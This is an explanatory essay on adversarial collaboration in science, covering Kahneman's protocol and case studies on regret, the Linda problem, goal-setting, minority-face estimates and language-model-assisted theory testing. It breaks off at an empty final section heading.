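# Adversarial collaboration: what happens when rival researchers design a test together

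## What is an adversarial collaboration, and what does it replace?

An adversarial collaboration is a joint project in which researchers with competing positions, called the adversaries, settle on a test or analysis beforehand and publish the outcome together. Many projects also have an arbiter, a neutral person trusted by both sides who rules on design disputes and keeps the record. Most examples come from psychology, but economists, neuroscientists and a few philosophers have also tried the method.

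In a 2024 project, rival researchers tested whether accuracy prompts work on people on the political right. These prompts ask people to consider whether a headline is correct, in the hope that they will then share less misinformation. American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025), an essay by advocates of adversarial collaboration, describes how the rivals pooled the data and analyzed them using the full range of choices an analyst might make. Party did matter, but whether the effect was weak among Republicans depended on how the analyst measured partisanship, whom the analyst excluded and which type of prompt was used. Working separately, each camp could have picked the analysis that suited it and reported it in good faith.

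Definitions of adversarial collaboration vary mostly in how much they require. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), who named the method in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, require both parties to agree on empirical tests and carry them out with an arbiter's help. The Templeton World Charity Foundation (2024), which funds adversarial collaborations on consciousness, expects a neutral third party to run the experiment and analyse the results in most cases. FORRT's open-science glossary entry, *Adversarial collaboration*, requires only that researchers with contradictory views work on one project. It omits the prior agreement on tests, which distinguishes the method from ordinary co-authorship between people who disagree.

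### Angry science

A scientist who thinks a published paper is wrong ordinarily writes a critique. The original author replies, the critic may get a rejoinder, and the exchange stops there or starts again in another journal. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this "angry science" in *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge. Kahneman, who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, had faced such critiques for decades, chiefly over his work with Amos Tversky on errors of judgement. He said that the critic summarises the target in caricature, refutes the weakest argument in the caricature and claims to have destroyed the whole position. Hardly anyone concedes anything. One of his critics, Gerd Gigerenzer, had published a first attack thirty-seven years earlier and, Kahneman said, was still criticising him.

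Kahneman disliked these exchanges so much that he stopped answering hostile papers and declined to review any manuscript that made him angry, a policy Tversky thought irresponsible. Many contradictions never lead to an exchange. American Scientist notes that two camps can publish opposite findings for decades and rarely engage with each other's work. Some of those conflicts are illusory. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, point out that scholars often use one word for different things, or measure one thing in different ways, and never check whether they are doing so.

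Lee Jussim, a social psychologist who has taken part in several adversarial collaborations and liked them, does not want the critique abolished. In *Adversarial Collaborations*, an online exchange with Clark and Ferguson, he flatly disagreed with Kahneman and argued that the way to correct the record is to try to correct it. His example was a review article arguing that Stalin and Castro could count as conservatives because both defended the status quo once they held power. No study could settle that, so somebody has to say in print that the definition is bad. Jussim is right about such cases. Joint research can replace critique and rejoinder when the dispute is about something the two sides could measure or analyse together, but critics are still needed to point out bad definitions and slips in logic.

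### Bias before any data exist

A better argument for the method applies even to researchers who never lose their temper. Kahneman argued that scientists can bias the literature when they choose which experiments to run, before they have any results to withhold. A theorist has a sense of how each possible study would turn out, and picks one that is likely to support the theory. Even if the data are sound and every result is published, the evidence still favours the theory, because the studies that might have contradicted it were never run.

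Much of this selection happens in operationalisation, the choice of what to measure as a stand-in for an idea in a theory. Some psychologists find that people overestimate their own abilities, and others find that people underestimate them. Suppose a psychologist from the first group asks people how well they drive, and one from the second asks how well they juggle. Each may get the expected answer, and their papers will contradict each other even though neither contains a mistake. *Keep your enemies close*, a 2022 paper arguing for adversarial collaboration, describes the deliberate version as cherry-picking definitions that shield a favoured theory from rejection.

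Kahneman admitted that he, too, accepted an experiment as a challenge only if it was done his way, in simple and natural situations, with a separate group answering each version of a question. Results from other designs did not seem real to him. An adversary does not share the theorist's preference for certain designs and will push for the study whose result the theorist would rather not see. In all three of Kahneman's own empirical collaborations, both sides made predictions that failed, which he came to think was likely and desirable. Three projects recalled by a participant are thin evidence that design bias is common, but they fit his account.

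### Three commitments

The University of Pennsylvania's Adversarial Collaboration Project, which supports scholars who want to work with their opponents, divides Kahneman's conception into three commitments. The adversaries first state each other's positions in terms that each side accepts as fair. They then design a test that both consider fair and that both admit, before seeing any data, could change their minds. Finally, they publish the results jointly, whatever the outcome.

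The middle commitment matters most. It requires a theorist to name in advance a result that would count against the theory. It also gives the opponent a say in how the theory is operationalised, which the theorist would otherwise decide alone.

Adversarial collaborators can publish together without agreeing on a conclusion. Mellers and colleagues wrote that they had disagreed at the start and still did, and their paper has separate sections in which Hertwig and Kahneman each interpret the same data. The group proposed judging such a project by whether it produced surprising results and new testable hypotheses. In an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *Inside the Psychologist's Studio*, Kahneman called the idea that all authors of a paper should agree "nonsensical".

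### From a theory to a test

Researchers can seldom derive a prediction from a theory alone. They also need auxiliary assumptions, which are beliefs about methods or conditions rather than about the theory itself. If a theory of consciousness predicts activity at the front of the brain and the electrodes detect none, the result counts against the theory only if we assume the electrodes covered the right spot. Chis-Ciure (2026), in *No Support Beyond Reach*, lists other assumptions from the same field, such as where to draw the boundary of a brain region and which frequency band to analyze. When a prediction fails, researchers can blame any of these assumptions instead of the theory.

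An adversarial collaboration is supposed to distinguish between rival theories, so each theory needs a prediction about the same experiment. But *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a report from one of the consciousness projects, explains that an experiment may suit one theory much better than its rivals. Advocates of the other theories then have to add auxiliary assumptions to get any prediction at all, and they have little confidence in it.

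When both sides do have predictions, a Bayes factor can express how strongly a result favours one of them. It is the number of times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other:

Bayes factor = P(data | hypothesis A) ÷ P(data | hypothesis B)

If theory A gave the observed result a 60% chance and theory B gave it 20%, the Bayes factor is 3 in favour of A. Readers update their beliefs by multiplying their prior odds by that number. Someone who thought the two theories equally likely should now put A at 75%, while someone who began at 10% for A should move only to 25%. Two adversaries can therefore accept the same data and the same Bayes factor, each update correctly, and still disagree about which theory is probably true. Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston (2023), in *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration*, recommend scoring rival theories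 this way over a series of studies, and they hold that a study can be informative without being decisive.

### What it is not

Several practices resemble adversarial collaboration. In a debate, the two sides prepare their cases separately and address an audience, without having to agree on what would count as losing. A red team, a term common in the technology industry, is a group of people whose job is to find the flaws in a product or a plan. American Scientist likens its members to the opposing members of an adversarial collaboration, and their motives are similar. But a red team usually has no theory of its own at risk, so only the product or plan is tested.

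A multi-laboratory replication repeats an existing study in many places to see whether the original result holds. It can show that an effect is real without settling whose theory explains it. It can also go ahead without the original author, which Kahneman thought was a mistake. He argued in print that replication should always be an adversarial collaboration, which annoyed the replicators. They answered that a paper's method section should be explicit enough for anyone to repeat the work without consulting its author.

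Preregistration is the practice people most often mistake for a substitute for adversarial collaboration. Researchers who preregister a study make a public, time-stamped record of their predictions, methods and analyses before seeing the data. In *Students' motives for restricting academic freedom*, for example, rival scholars preregistered four hypotheses about why students support restrictions on speakers. One side expected the motive to be discrimination against conservative views, while the other expected it to be concern for professional standards and for vulnerable groups. The first side also preregistered that 20% support for restrictions would count as a problem, a figure the paper describes as somewhat arbitrary.

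Preregistration stops a researcher from moving the threshold afterwards, but on its own it does nothing about bias in the study's design. The researcher still chooses the initial threshold and the method, so a lone team can preregister a study that its theory was bound to pass. Preregistration works well with adversarial collaboration, and Kahneman thought the combination particularly useful.

### With data and without

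Some adversarial collaborations gather no data and produce only a joint text. *Adversarial alignment enables competing models to engage in cooperative theory building* (Ellemers, Fiske and colleagues, 2020) combines rival accounts of how people form stereotypes. According to the press report *Collaborating with a team of rivals can resolve conflict—and advance science* (2020), the five authors spent a week in an Amsterdam hotel and produced a shared theory paper.

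The Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference runs a programme of adversarial collaborations. Each team publishes a proposal for open comment, debates it at a workshop and then usually writes a position paper on what its members dispute and how experiments might resolve it. *Generative Adversarial Collaborations* (Blohm, Isik and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of fifteen such teams. Some found that most of their disagreement disappeared once they had defined their terms. More often, teams needed long discussions to agree on definitions and still disagreed in part afterwards.

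Without data, though, no outside evidence can surprise the participants. In *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, McQueen and Müller (2026), who work in philosophy and the foundations of physics, concede that this makes it much harder to get a theorist to revise anything. To address this, they set a condition for publishing. The critic first builds the strongest version of the theory under its advocate's supervision, and only then raises objections. The pair can publish if the advocate admits that the theory needs revising, or if the critic admits that a new and non-obvious argument has saved it. They can't publish if the advocate can meet every objection with stock answers.

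Both forms are less suited to disputes over values. Parker (2024), in *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, argues that a method designed for experts who disagree on an empirical question is likely to work poorly where facts, values and lived experience are hard to separate.

One version of adversarial collaboration has no human adversaries. In *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences*, Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish (2026) had language-model agents represent three classic theories of how people sort things into categories, while the system wrote candidate models and chose informative experiments. In simulations, the system recovered the theory known to be true, though less reliably in the hardest settings. This is a promising way to compare theories, but the participants have no reputations to lose.

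### From 1988 to the consciousness projects

Researchers used the method before it had a name. In 1988 Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who had obtained conflicting results on goal-setting, published experiments they had designed together, with Edwin Locke as mediator. Kahneman did not know of this work when he began his own series of collaborations, which covered regret (1998), probability judgement (2001) and loss aversion (2005). The 2001 paper presented the method as new. After Locke wrote to point out that it was not, the journal printed an *Erratum* (2001) with an apology.

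Interest in adversarial collaboration grew after psychology's replication crisis, when many published findings did not hold up as other researchers repeated the studies. Korbmacher, Azevedo and colleagues (2023), in *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, date the loss of confidence to several controversies in 2011. The best-known check, in 2015, repeated 100 studies. The replicators judged only 39% of the replications successful, and the effects were on average about half their original size. Isch and colleagues list seventeen publications on adversarial collaboration, seven from 1988 to 2012 and ten from 2015 to 2024, which is more modest than the "great flowering" Kahneman described in the aftermath of the crisis. They searched mainly in 2022 and mainly for work that used the label, so they will have missed some.

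The largest projects concern consciousness. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's programme began in 2018, according to *Accelerating Research on Consciousness*, by the programme's designer. Kahneman said its budget was twenty million dollars for five collaborations. Neutral laboratories collect the data, and Kahneman had heard that some of the theorists found giving up control quite disconcerting.

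## How do rivals design a test that both accept?

Kahneman ran his first published adversarial collaboration with friends. The next one, with Ralph Hertwig, was harder. Hertwig had been a student of Gigerenzer and often worked with him, and Kahneman recalled that he and Hertwig really wanted to win and did not entirely trust each other. Their 2001 paper with Barbara Mellers includes an eight-point protocol for future adversarial collaborations. Kahneman had drafted an earlier version, and the three revised it to include rules they thought would have made their own project go better.

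A more recent dispute shows how the steps work in practice. In 2022 the psychologist Rasha Kardosh and four colleagues reported that people overestimate the share of ethnic-minority faces in a display. In their key experiment, White American participants saw displays in which either Black or White faces made up 25% of the total. They overestimated this share more when the minority was Black. Kardosh's team concluded that people's knowledge of who is a minority in society adds to the error.

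Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, proposed that darker faces had stood out more because all the faces appeared on a white background. They repeated the experiment on white and black backgrounds with 199 participants in total, and the pattern depended on the background. Light and dark grey discs, which carry no social information, produced a similar pattern in another 195 participants. Kardosh's side replied with a preregistered replication of its original result. The two camps then ran a joint study.

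### Choosing the adversaries and an arbiter

Under the 2001 protocol, a researcher who is tempted to write a critique should first consider proposing joint research instead. Cowan, Belletier and colleagues (2020), in *How do scientific views change?*, drew up advice after several years of joint work between three laboratories with rival theories of working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. They recommend partners who are willing to compromise at least on the method and who state their views precisely enough for others to know what they expect. They warn that some disagreements are too emotional for the two sides to work together, possibly including the debate over recovered memories of childhood abuse. They also suggest limiting the project to two to four laboratories, because each side needs a lot of time, preferably in person, to explain its views.

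Partners chosen for being agreeable may not be the people who keep the dispute going. If two moderates settle their differences, the rest of each camp can ignore them. One safeguard is to recruit the people who wrote the disputed papers. *Students' motives for restricting academic freedom*, for example, has two authors of the original work as proponents, two critics of its conclusions, and an impartial referee. The joint paper on minority faces has eighteen authors, including three of the five who wrote the original study and all four who wrote the critique.

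The 2001 protocol makes an arbiter optional, but Mellers and colleagues recommend one when the theoretical differences are deep or the two laboratories run experiments in very different ways. The arbiter settles disputes, keeps the record, coordinates the work, collects and controls the data, and has the casting vote on where to publish. Because the arbiter has these powers, Kahneman and Hertwig looked for someone they both trusted and chose Mellers.

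In the working-memory laboratories, postdoctoral researchers helped to break deadlocks, without an outside arbiter. They were less committed to any one theory than the senior scientists. Using postdocs is cheaper than bringing in an outsider, and they know the experiments well. But a postdoc may need a reference from one of the adversaries, so their neutrality is less certain than an outsider's.

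### Putting the disagreement into words

Adversaries often begin by arguing against something the other side does not believe. Cowan and colleagues recommend that the listener ask what the speaker means, beyond the literal words, and that the speaker then restate the view in words that fit the meaning better. The view itself sometimes shifts a little during the exchange.

Their example concerns the "central executive", a supposed part of the mind that decides what to do with the information in working memory. Robert Logie, one of the adversaries, had proposed dropping the idea because it suggests a little person inside the head. A rival could think he was denying that mental effort exists, but some of his collaborators had heard him say "mental effort" and "work harder" in a public lecture. On reflection, the group was not sure that its members disagreed about this at all.

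In the dispute over minority faces, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, used language models to help extract and organise each camp's claims and identify the central disagreements. The two camps already agreed on a good deal. Gayet and colleagues had accepted that people overestimate whatever is rare in a display, including blue marbles among red ones. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, also begin from the general tendency that people notice and remember rare things, and minorities are by definition relatively rare. The remaining, narrower question was whether people overestimate a minority in the display even more when the same group is a minority in their own community.

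A language model can organise a long argument quickly, and it has no earlier paper to defend. But it can leave out a distinction that one side considers essential, and that omission will carry over into the design of the experiment. The adversaries still need to approve the wording themselves.

### Agreeing on what to measure

The next step is operationalisation, where adversaries can accept the same measure while expecting opposite results. Hertwig thought that a well-known error in probability judgement came partly from an ambiguous "and" in the question. He proposed a clearer wording that he expected to remove the error. Kahneman accepted the wording but predicted that the error would remain.

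Part of Hertwig's case rested on an experiment he had not published. Under the protocol, if the adversaries disagree about unpublished data, their first study should include a replication that both accept. Otherwise one side can keep appealing to results that the other has no reason to believe.

A measure can also be unfair to a theory if it leaves out the conditions the theory requires. One of the three theories of working memory predicted that two tasks would not interfere with each other, but only if the difficulty of each task suited the person doing it. The laboratories therefore adjusted both tasks until each participant got about 80% of the answers right. The other two theories did not need this adjustment, but their advocates agreed that it improved the method.

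In the minority-face dispute, the researchers could easily measure the error by comparing participants' estimates of a percentage with the true figure, but isolating the cause was harder. In the original experiment, Black faces were both darker than White faces and a minority in the participants' society, so either fact could explain the result. The collaborators decided to vary both the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities and the faces in the display.

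### Finding where the predictions differ

Agreed measures are of little use if both theories predict the same result. Cowan and colleagues advise adversaries to focus on their most fundamental disagreement and look for the design for which their predictions differ most. Ideally, the design would test for two effects, one that only the first theory predicts and one that only the second predicts.

Often one theory predicts an effect and the other predicts none. In a conventional significance test, failing to find an effect does not count as support for either theory. A Bayes factor can show that the data favour "no effect", and so can support the second theory.

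The design of the minority-face study works by comparison across communities. Call the two ethnic groups A and B, and suppose that A is the minority in community *a* and B is the minority in community *b*. Let O(A, *a*) be the average overestimate of A faces by people from community *a*, when A faces are the minority in the display. The quantity of interest is then:

D = [O(A, *a*) − O(A, *b*)] + [O(B, *b*) − O(B, *a*)]

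Suppose A faces stand out against the background, which adds six percentage points to everyone's estimate. Those six points appear in both O(A, *a*) and O(A, *b*), so they cancel in D. D should be zero if brightness is the whole explanation, and positive if estimates depend on which group is the minority in the participants' own community.

Language models generated the first candidate designs, and the human collaborators refined them into two preregistered experiments. These varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnicity of the participants' communities in combination. This deals well with the objection about brightness, but communities differ in more than their proportions. For example, people may see fewer faces from a group that is rare where they live, so a positive D could reflect either unfamiliarity or knowing that the group is a minority.

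Some collaborations will end at this stage because the adversaries can't agree on a design. Cowan and colleagues think this is less likely when a grant pays for postdocs whose main job is the joint experiments.

### Recording the predictions

Before the first study, the adversaries are supposed to look for results that would change their minds, "at least to some extent", and to say how they would interpret results that contradicted their theories. Under the 2001 protocol, the arbiter records their answers. Kahneman and Hertwig had argued about exactly what each had predicted, and Kahneman concluded that a project like theirs needs a lot of note-taking.

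Cowan and colleagues say it would be a "grave mistake" to go ahead without preregistration, because at least one group would probably suspect another of changing its predictions afterwards.

Cowan and colleagues admit that they could not always tell afterwards which of their predictions came from the core of a theory and which a group had made only because it had to enter something. The procedure required every group to predict every outcome, often under considerable time pressure. They think they should have discussed the ground rules for predictions openly, and they now consider it acceptable for a theory to make no prediction about part of an experiment.

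A failed prediction should count more against a theory when its advocate made the prediction confidently. Suppose theory B gives a result a 30% chance, and the result does not appear. If theory A gave it a 90% chance, the Bayes factor is 0.7 ÷ 0.1, or 7 in favour of B. If A's advocate was close to guessing, at 55%, the factor is 0.7 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.6. If advocates record only whether they expect the result, the two failures count equally. Recording a probability with each prediction would avoid this.

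Adversaries also need to agree on what a result would mean, which is harder than agreeing on what they expect. For example, a critic in the academic-freedom project could accept the measured level of support for restrictions and still reject the proponents' threshold for calling it a problem.

### Running the first study, and then another

Researchers who control the data can delay or block publication of a result they dislike. Mellers and colleagues therefore put the data under the arbiter's control. If one adversary stops cooperating, the arbiter may publish with the other and report what happened. The large consciousness projects rely on neutral laboratories instead. In the working-memory project, two of the three laboratories ran each study at the same time, so the groups had a replication from the start.

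Rivals also need to agree on the analysis beforehand. If they postpone the kind of choices that mattered in the work on accuracy prompts, they will end up arguing about them after seeing the results. Cowan and colleagues recommend running the preregistered analyses first. The team can then add others if the planned ones do not distinguish between the theories, as long as it labels them as afterthoughts.

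Kahneman thought the key to the protocol was an advance agreement that the first study will be inconclusive and that each side may then propose another experiment. He reasoned that before the data come in, theorists find it hard to imagine how their theory could survive a result it seems to rule out. Once they know the result, they can work backwards to a slightly altered theory that fits. Someone who agreed that a test was fair may therefore sincerely decide that it was not. The further experiments let each side test these second thoughts.

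The 2001 project followed this plan. After the first experiment, Hertwig suspected that the "filler" item, which participants judged alongside the critical one, had distorted the answers, so he asked for a version without it. Kahneman suspected that people reasoned more analytically when they saw the critical item alone, so he asked for a version with several fillers. Each follow-up came out much as its proposer had expected. The authors could easily imagine more experiments, but they stopped there because they had agreed on one each.

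Cowan and colleagues approve of the fixed limit but regret that it tended to end the collaboration. They would keep it for a single article and plan further articles from the start. Another drawback of the rule is that an adversary risks less by agreeing to the first study if everyone knows it will not settle the matter. The protocol still requests that each side name results that would change its mind somewhat, but a side could name results that would change it only slightly.

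### Publishing without agreeing

Under the protocol, all participants agree beforehand to co-author the article. The arbiter can write the introduction, the results and the conclusions that everyone accepts. If the adversaries still disagree, each writes a separate discussion, to a length they settled in advance. Anyone with more to say can say where to find it in a footnote.

The remaining rules are meant to keep the agreement intact until the paper appears. The participants set deadlines for the experiments and the writing, since "delay is likely to breed discord". They also warn the journal's editor that they may be unable to make major revisions. A paragraph that a reviewer wants changed may have taken them weeks to negotiate.

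Nelson Cowan had seen the problem in an earlier dispute with Michel Treisman over short-term memory. At a journal editor's suggestion, the two men ran a new study together, but they could not agree on what the results meant. The editor suggested splitting the discussion section, but Cowan thought it was too short to split, so they compromised on the text. Cowan and colleagues remark that the reward of publishing in a prestigious journal made the compromise easier. Isch and colleagues, however, found one collaboration whose authors gave up on a joint article and published separate papers.

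Separate discussions seem the better choice when the disagreement is real. Cowan and colleagues suspect that each of their three groups would have written a discussion more favourable to its own theory if it had worked alone. Compromise removes that slant, but they acknowledge that it can also remove bold arguments that readers might have wanted.

The minority-face collaborators published together in the journal that had carried the original dispute. Participants in their experiments overestimated the share of minority faces, and the overestimate was larger when the group was also a minority in the participants' communities. These results support Kardosh's side on the disputed question. The grey-disc finding still matters, because brightness can still distort estimates even if it is not the whole explanation. After the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged,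 though they did not necessarily reach the same conclusion.

The language models' contribution is less clear. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues suggest that such a tool can lower the barriers to collaboration and make the process seem fairer, because it acts as an impartial observer. But they did not compare AI-assisted collaboration with the ordinary method or any other way of resolving a dispute. These camps might have reached the same design and result with a good human arbiter.

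### Automating the adversaries

In a simulation published in April 2026, Chandramouli and colleagues had language-model agents argue for three theories of categorisation. According to the generalized context model (GCM), people compare a new item with examples they remember. Under RULEX, they use a simple rule and memorise the exceptions. Under SUSTAIN, they group similar items into clusters and add a new cluster when an item does not fit.

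A separate program writes computer models that put each theory into practice. The system works out where the models' predictions differ, and the agents propose experiments. It then picks the experiment with the highest expected information gain, a measure of how much the result should reduce uncertainty about which theory is right:

expected information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the result

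If two theories start out equally likely, the uncertainty about which is right is one bit. An experiment removes all of that uncertainty if the theories make opposite and certain predictions, and none if they make the same prediction. Most real experiments remove much less than the whole bit. If one theory gives a result a 60% chance and the other gives it 20%, the expected reduction is only about an eighth of a bit, which is a reason to plan a series of studies.

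After the system registers the predictions and receives the result, it updates its beliefs about the theories. The agents interpret the result, criticise their rivals and may revise their auxiliary assumptions before the cycle repeats.

Chandramouli and colleagues simulated participants' answers using one of the three theories, then checked whether the system could identify which one. They replaced a share of the answers with random ones, at four levels from zero to 40%. With no random answers, the system identified all three theories every time. As the share rose, it still identified GCM every time, and it identified SUSTAIN at a high rate except at 40%. Its success with RULEX fell quickly, and above 10% it could no longer identify that theory.

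Researchers can check whether the procedure chose the correct theory in a simulation, where they know the answer, but not with human participants. The simulation also exposed a likely bias in the program that writes the models, which may favour ones that resemble GCM and SUSTAIN. If people categorised by rules and exceptions, and their answers were fairly noisy, the system could pick the wrong theory and no one would notice.

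The simulation can't show which theory is true of people, or how the system would behave if all three were false. People also make mistakes that are more systematic than random answers. Chandramouli and colleagues plan to replace the hand-built models with a more powerful simulator of human behaviour, and eventually with data from real people.

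## What did Kahneman's collaborations and their forerunner settle?

In the 1980s, two psychologists who studied goals at work kept getting contradictory results. Miriam Erez found that people commit to a goal more firmly, and perform better, when they have first discussed it in a group. Gary Latham found that taking part in setting a goal makes no substantial difference, so a manager can simply assign one. In their joint experiments of 1988, with Edwin Locke as mediator, they tried to find out why their results differed. *It Was Science at Its Best*, a retrospective from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, describes how they did it.

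### A difference in the instructions

Latham and Erez reviewed each other's studies and then, with Locke present, listed the differences in procedure that might explain their conflicting results. Latham thought his tasks had mattered more to participants because some were real jobs, while Erez had used exercises such as simulated scheduling. Latham's participants dealt with a single supervisor or experimenter, and Erez's discussed the goal in groups of five or six. Half of Erez's participants had set their own goal before the experimenters introduced another, and they may have felt misled when the new one was very high. Erez also worked in Israel, which has a more collectivist culture than the United States and Canada, where Latham worked.

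The remaining difference was how the experimenters spoke to participants. Latham's experimenters thanked them for coming, told them who had commissioned the work and said the goal was difficult but attainable. Erez's told them what score to reach and how many minutes they had.

The adversaries planned two experiments, kept two more in reserve and ran all four. Participants did as well with an assigned goal as with one they had helped to set, as long as the experimenter presented the assigned goal in a supportive way instead of just announcing it, an approach the researchers called "tell and sell". The other differences either had little effect or changed people's commitment to the goal but not their performance.

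Latham and Erez had therefore been comparing participation with two different things. Participation can look valuable next to a bare order, but it adds little if the person giving the order is friendly and encouraging. This fits Latham's position better than Erez's, but it also explains her results. An outside reviewer might never have found this explanation, because published method sections often omit details like the tone of the instructions.

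All three added commentaries to the article, and some disagreement remained. Latham called the experience "science at its best". Erez thought the procedure was as important as the result, since other researchers could use it. Locke was struck by how many ways procedures can differ among scholars supposedly studying the same thing. The article also disclosed mistakes by the experimenters, which journal articles seldom do.

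### Hot and wistful regrets

Kahneman's first published collaboration was about which regrets hurt more. He had claimed that people are more likely to regret something they did than something they failed to do. In one example, two investors hold shares in company A, and each would have made $100,000 more from shares in company B. One never owned B, while the other sold B to buy A. Kahneman expected the one who sold to feel more regret, even though the two are equally well off, and he had data to support this.

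Tom Gilovich and Victoria Medvec had found that old people spend much more time regretting the things they did not do than the things they did. In *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, they proposed that both findings were right at different times, because actions cause more pain at first but people regret their failures to act more in the long run. In two of their experiments, they asked people how others would feel in various scenarios, and in another they asked participants about their own regrets from two periods of their lives.

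Kahneman answered that old people do not really kick themselves over missed chances, and that their regret is wistful and almost pleasant. Gilovich and Medvec thought such regrets could be troubling. The rivals now had a testable question about what people feel when they regret something.

Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman (1998) ran three studies of the emotions that go with regrets over action and inaction. They reported in *Varieties of regret* that regrets over actions brought mainly "hot" emotions such as anger. Regrets over inaction brought wistful feelings such as nostalgia, as Kahneman had argued, but also despair and misery, as Gilovich and Medvec had maintained. Both sides had described a real kind of regret but had been too quick to treat it as typical.

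The paper is subtitled "a debate and partial resolution", and its three authors thought they had established considerable common ground. In his Edge lecture, Kahneman said more bluntly that "everyone was wrong", because delayed regret turned out to be mostly wistful but sometimes intense.

Later researchers did not always report the full compromise. Kedia (2010), introducing new studies of regret, summarised the 1998 result as showing that people feel hot emotions about actions and wistful ones about failures to act. That summary leaves out despair, the part of the result that supported Gilovich and Medvec.

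The pattern that started the argument, that regrets shift towards inaction as people look further back, has held up with qualifications. According to the news site Silicon Canals, a large preregistered replication in 2022 supported it in three of four tests, mostly with smaller effects. A 2023 field study of 2,600 people also found the shift, but missed chances did not clearly dominate their lifetime regrets.

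### Linda the bank teller

Kahneman's dispute with Ralph Hertwig began with a story about Linda, a fictional woman who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. When Tversky and Kahneman asked people to rank statements about her by probability, most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than a bank teller.

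This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller:

P(bank teller and feminist) ≤ P(bank teller)

Psychologists call the mistake the conjunction error. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to "representativeness": people judge how closely Linda resembles their picture of a typical member of each group. She seems more like a typical feminist bank teller than a typical bank teller.

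Gigerenzer argued that errors like this shrink or disappear when people are asked about frequencies instead of probabilities, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found that frequencies help when the same person answers both questions, since that person can see that one category includes the other. In 1996 they put the frequency questions to separate groups, and the error reappeared. Those asked about "bank tellers and active feminists" gave a higher average estimate than those asked about "bank tellers".

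Hertwig attributed the result to the ambiguity of the word "and". An invitation to "friends and colleagues", for example, includes everyone who is either. Participants who read the question about Linda this way would count all the bank tellers plus all the feminists, so their higher number would not be a mistake.

He had tested this in Munich with groups of 30 students, who estimated how many of 1,000 women fit a description. The average estimate was 132 for "bank tellers" and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Three in ten students who judged the "and" phrase asked, without prompting, which meaning the experimenter intended.

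Kahneman accepted that "and" can be ambiguous but did not believe that it had misled his participants. He thought that "who are" had removed the error because it strongly hints that the feminists are a subset of the bank tellers, and both he and Hertwig expected no error with that wording. Their predictions differed on Hertwig's next suggestion for a clearer wording, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", with which only Kahneman expected the error. Kahneman also proposed "feminist bank tellers", which contains no "and", and predicted the error there too.

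Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Each participant judged only one of the competing descriptions, so the error would appear as a higher average estimate for the combined description than for "bank tellers". In the first experiment, participants also estimated how many women like Linda were high school teachers, as a filler item. The table shows the average estimates out of 100 women. An asterisk marks estimates significantly higher than the one for "bank tellers" in the same experiment.

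| Description | Experiment 1 (one filler) | Experiment 2 (no filler) | Experiment 3 (five fillers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9* | 30.4* | 26.4* |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2* | 21.8 | 22.8* |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6* | 23.1 | not tested |
| Feminist bank tellers | 32.3* | not tested | not tested |
| Average participants per group | 108 | 96 | 40 |

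The first experiment did not support Hertwig's predictions. "And are" produced the same conjunction error as "and", and so did "feminist bank tellers", as Kahneman had predicted. But "who are" also failed to remove the error, which neither man had expected. A second story, about a man named James from a bohemian family who might be an artist or a Republican, produced no conjunction error with any wording.

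Hertwig's follow-up came next and used no fillers. The error disappeared with "and are" and "who are" and remained only with "and", as he had originally predicted. The same happened with James and a third story. In Kahneman's follow-up, participants ranked the target description and five fillers before giving any numbers. The error returned with "and are", this time for both Linda and James.

Nobody had predicted that the filler items would matter so much. Mellers and colleagues agreed that people who see other items make comparisons, and that this makes the error more likely. The answers provided some evidence for this. In the first experiment, about two-thirds of participants gave estimates for the target and the filler that added up to 100%, although nobody had told them to, compared with only a third in Munich. The error was more common among participants whose estimates added up to 100%,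 which may be why "who are" had worked in Munich and failed in Ohio.

Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed about why comparison has this effect. Hertwig pointed out that the estimate for "bank tellers" fell from 21.4 in the second experiment to 14.3 in the third, while the estimate for "and are" hardly moved. He thought experimenters could make the error appear or disappear by their choice of fillers. He conceded that ambiguity mattered less when fillers were present, but he thought it explained the second experiment well.

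Kahneman thought the first and third experiments had "conclusively rejected" the ambiguity explanation. The result of the second completely surprised him. He supposed that people who see one item on its own think more carefully and notice what "and are" implies, whereas comparing items encourages them to judge by resemblance. He acknowledged that he had added this auxiliary assumption after seeing the result, but he derived new predictions from it. A small extra mental task should bring the error back when there are no fillers, and reading the items aloud should reduce the error when there are fillers.

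Hertwig's comparison between the second and third experiments has a weakness. The second used paid students in Ohio, and the third used unpaid volunteers in a class at Berkeley, who had to rank the items first. Any of these differences could have lowered the estimate for "bank tellers". The third experiment was also small, and its gap of 8.5 points between "and are" and "bank tellers" has a standard error of about 4, so it only just reached significance.

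In a much larger replication, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues tested 1,032 people in four groups and found the error again in the Linda story. They concluded that neither frequencies nor the ambiguity of "and" accounts for it. This is good evidence against Hertwig's original explanation, but it came twenty years after the collaboration. In 2001 Kahneman and Hertwig could each fit the results into his own theory, which Cowan and colleagues regard as typical of short collaborations.

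### Is spending money a loss?

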